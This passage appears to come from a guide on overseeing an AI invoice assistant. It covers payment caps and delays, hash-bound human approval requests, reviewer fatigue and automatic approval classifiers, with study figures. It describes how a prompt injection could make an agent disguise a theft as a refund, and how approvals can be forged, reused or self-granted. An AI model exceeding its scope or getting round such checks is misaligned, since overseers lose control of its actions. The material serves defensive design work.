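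Let *B* be the bank balance, *C* the daily cap, *d* the delay in working days, and *D* the number of working days between the first bad payment request and the moment someone notices. If *D* is no more than *d*, the team can cancel all the bad payments. Otherwise, the most that can leave the account is the smaller of *B* and *C* × (*D* − *d*). The table uses the illustrative figures above and assumes that no new money comes in.

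| Arrangement | Noticed after 1 day | Noticed after 3 days | Noticed after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or delay | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Delay only | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cap only | $24,000 | $72,000 | $360,000 |
| Cap and delay | $0 | $24,000 | $312,000 |

The delay alone gives no protection after the two days have passed, because the assistant could have queued the whole balance on the first day. The cap alone always lets some money through. Together they work well if someone checks the queue every day or two, but if nobody looks for three weeks, they save only $88,000. The main weakness of a delay, compared with confirmation by a person, is that the payment goes out if nobody does anything.

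The money would also go to accounts in the company's supplier records, so honest suppliers would return most of it. The figures in the table matter most if someone has tampered with those records.

The cap can also delay legitimate payments. At the end of a month, $30,000 of genuine invoices might fall due on one day, and $6,000 would have to wait. An attacker could also send enough plausible invoices to use up the day's allowance and delay the real ones. The finance team needs a way to raise the cap for a day, but the assistant's credential must not allow the assistant to raise it. A patient thief can stay under any cap, so someone still has to compare payments with deliveries every month.

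The company can also hold the assistant's emails before sending them. Nobody is likely to be watching during a ten-minute delay, so human review adds little protection, but software has time to compare the messages. A filter that checks the whole queue could catch a disclosure split between two messages, provided the second is queued before the first is sent.

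## Choosing which actions need human approval

Approval is a safer default than a delay for an action that the company can't do without and nobody can undo, because a delayed payment still goes out if nobody cancels it. A finance manager who reviews the payment may also know something the software doesn't, such as that the delivery never arrived, even though the invoice, supplier and account number are all genuine.

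Human approvers also miss some dangerous actions and block some safe ones. In one large test, people missed far more dangerous actions than a classifier did. How well they do depends heavily on what each request shows and how many requests they get.

### What a sound request contains

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they run, with the approval step built into either the tool or the downstream system, both of which are outside the model. If the model wrote the approval request, a prompt injection could make it describe a theft as a routine refund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks, where reviewers get harmless-looking summaries.

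Software should build each approval request from the tool call's own arguments and from records the agent can't edit. A request to pay an invoice should give the amount, the last digits of the account number, the matching order and delivery note, and a warning that the bank can't recall the money. "Pay this week's invoice from Hill & Co.?" leaves all of this out. Anything unusual should come first, such as an amount three times the supplier's previous highest.

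The approval must also cover that call and no other. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) devotes 31 of its 313 test cases to attacks on this link, such as changing a file after someone has approved it, reusing an old approval or forging an approval's identifier. A developer can block these attacks as follows:

1. Software saves the exact call, with the contents of any file it uses, and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes.
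2. The reviewer sees the saved call. The approval service records the decision with the hash, the reviewer's name and an expiry time.
3. Just before the call runs, the policy layer computes the hash again and refuses the call if the two differ.
4. The policy layer marks the approval as used, so the agent can't repeat the action.

If the approval service is down, the action has to wait. The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests, which it could do if the company emailed approval links to a mailbox the agent can read.

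### How carefully people review

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently object when they have something substantial to read.

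In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

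The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a product decision to justify. People may well be more careful with their own files, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Fatigue doesn't explain all of it either, because the testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%.

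People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant for email, travel and payments through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They were least likely to block a phone call to the airport, which 88% approved and which would have done little harm. Excluding that call, they blocked about two-thirds of the overreach. The descriptions were in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved, which may be why these participants did so much better than testers reading shell commands.

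Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants caught 28 of 71 defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Participants were reviewing code, which takes longer than approving an action, but a company could similarly record how long its approvers spend on each request.

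Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't reliably take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to say this (70%) than those who reported none (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavier users may hear about more incidents.

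### How well automatic approval works

In Anthropic's own tests, the automatic mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

An outside test produced much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents on maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about whose files or jobs the agent could act on.

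| Test | Who decided | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Paid testers | 86% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's experiment | Claude Code's automatic mode | 11% | Not reported |
| Yan's simulated day | People asked about every action | 40% | 6% |
| Yang and colleagues' tasks | Claude Code's automatic mode | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues' tasks | Codex's automatic review | 93% | 10% |
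| Yang and colleagues' tasks | Qwen Code's automatic mode | 80% | 31% |

The automatic mode missed 11% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment and 54% of the unauthorised actions in Yang and colleagues' test, largely because the tests posed different problems. The commands in Anthropic's experiment looked dangerous. In Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result, so the classifier had no access to it. The sample for Claude Code was also small, at 24 unauthorised actions, and repeated runs missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

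Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. When the agents redid the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so a real user's would be less complete. Still, taking a minute to state the scope at the start probably does more good than approving dozens of commands later. But the sentence is only a prompt rule, so it can't replace an enforced limit on an irreversible action.

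### The review load for the invoice assistant

Suppose the invoice assistant, with its original broad access, makes 120 tool calls each working day. Of these, 80 only read data, 15 send email, 15 move or delete email, and 10 make payments. One in 100 of the calls that change something is harmful. A careful review takes two minutes because the reviewer has to find the order and the delivery note. The table uses these illustrative figures and a month of 20 working days.

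| What needs approval | Requests per day | Careful review per day | Harmful requests per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 120 | 4 hours | 8 |
| Every call that changes something | 40 | 80 minutes | 8 |
| Every payment | 10 | 20 minutes | 2 |
| Payments over $500 | 4 | 8 minutes | 0.8 |
| Payments over $2,000 | 1 | 2 minutes | 0.2 |

Reviewers are unlikely to spend four hours a day on these requests. Participants in Yan's study took about 142 seconds to make 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, a reviewer could get through all 120 requests in 16 minutes, but would not have time to open the delivery notes.

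*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as approval requests accumulate. The reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With 120 requests a day, that reviewer would catch about half of the harmful ones. In the simulation, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. These results follow from the assumed fatigue, which nobody has measured for this kind of work, and real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. But an attacker could exploit any decline in reliability by hiding one bad request among many routine ones.

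Requiring approval only for payments would cut the requests from 40 a day to ten, but six harmful emails and deletions a month would then go unreviewed. Narrowing the assistant's access first makes this acceptable. Those six actions can do little damage if the assistant has no delete tool and can email only the supplier on record, in a session that holds only that supplier's messages. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in the documentation for its coding agent Codex, similarly recommends fixing the boundary first if too many mundane actions need review.

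The company can then choose a payment threshold by comparing the cost of review with the losses it prevents. Suppose reviewers cost $50 an hour and catch 60% of harmful payments. Six payments a day are under $500, averaging $250, and about 1.2 of them a month are harmful. Reviewing them takes four hours a month, which costs $200 and prevents about 1.2 × $250 × 0.6 = $180 of losses. Three payments a day are between $500 and $2,000, averaging $1,000, and about 0.6 of them a month are harmful. Reviewing those costs $100 a month and prevents about 0.6 × $1,000 × 0.6 = $360 of losses. So $500 is a reasonable threshold. An attacker who learned the threshold would keep each payment just below it, so the company should also require approval once the day's unreviewed payments reach a set total.

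With that threshold, a harmful payment reaches the reviewer about every five weeks. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, one gets through roughly every three months (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 a month), not counting the small payments nobody reviews. If the reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, two would get through every three months. The $8,000 limit on each payment still matters because the reviewer will miss some harmful payments.

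### When to let software approve

Asking people to approve fewer actions could leave them more attention for the serious ones, and companies increasingly design for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to a person, and that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent decides whether to allow actions that cross a sandbox boundary.

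There is little direct evidence that fewer approval requests make people more attentive. For one group in Yan's study, a model screened the actions first, which cut the requests from 18 to ten. All seven cases of overreach still reached the participants, who blocked 53.9% of them, slightly less than the group that decided on every action. Removing nearly half the requests did not make people visibly more careful, though a session of a few minutes can't show the effects of a full day's fatigue.

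A better argument for automatic approval is that users often wouldn't review actions carefully without it. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned permission checks off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off. A classifier that misses one harmful action in six is much better than no check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

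For most agents, software can handle nearly all actions without human approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 120 calls a day would generate about one approval request a day. The invoice assistant is unusual because 25 of its 120 daily calls send emails or money, so its developer can't rely on the average.

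Automatic approval is much less suitable for irreversible actions than for reversible ones, where people can correct some of the classifier's mistakes afterwards. Many experienced users already work this way, letting more sessions run without approvals than new users do but interrupting the agent more often. A single call deleted PocketOS's database, so interrupting would not have saved it. A classifier may also approve an action that it has classified as not clearly authorised by the user. After Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because it rated the impact as small or reversible.

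Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, so the user has to run them personally or leave automatic mode. A developer can treat every irreversible action whose potential loss exceeds a set limit the same way, preferably with a rule in the policy layer. Automatic mode is now the default, so anyone who relies on Claude Code's approval prompts should also check that it is switched off.

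### One approver, two approvers or a delay

A second approver, like a second guardrail, helps only if they catch cases the first one misses. Someone who approves a request just because the first person did adds no protection, so the software should hide each person's decision until both have answered. Giving the two people different checks also helps. For an invoice payment, for example, one could match the invoice to the delivery while the other phones the supplier on a number already on file.

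Two approvers also protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, which one approver can't do, but they take twice as long and block more legitimate payments.

The table compares these arrangements with a two-day delay in which the finance team gets a notice of each payment. Its figures are based on the assumptions that each reviewer catches 60% of harmful payments and that somebody reads the notice in time for 80% of them.

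| Arrangement | Harmful payments that go out, per 100 | Review time per payment | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 40 | 2 minutes | The money stays |
| Two independent approvers | 16 | 4 minutes | The money stays |
| Delay with notice | 52 | 1.6 minutes | The money goes out |

A delay prevents the least harm, but the company's bills still get paid on time when the finance team is away. It suits the payments under $500, which go to accounts already on record. One approver is enough for larger payments to the same accounts. Those payments wait two days anyway, so the approver can review them in one sitting instead of answering prompts all day.

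The company should require a second approver only for changes to a supplier's bank details. Every limit on the assistant's payments depends on those records, and one false entry would send that supplier's later payments to a thief. Such changes are rare. If there are two a month and both approvers spend ten minutes on each, the checks take 40 minutes a month.

Neither approver should benefit from approving a request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating approvers from anyone who benefits from the result, rotating them between tasks, and planting test requests among the real ones. If an approver misses a test request, the company can give them a break, different duties or more training. The payment service must recognise test requests and never pay them. Twenty test requests a year would give the finance team a rough estimate of its own miss rate, which could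 replace the 40% assumed here.
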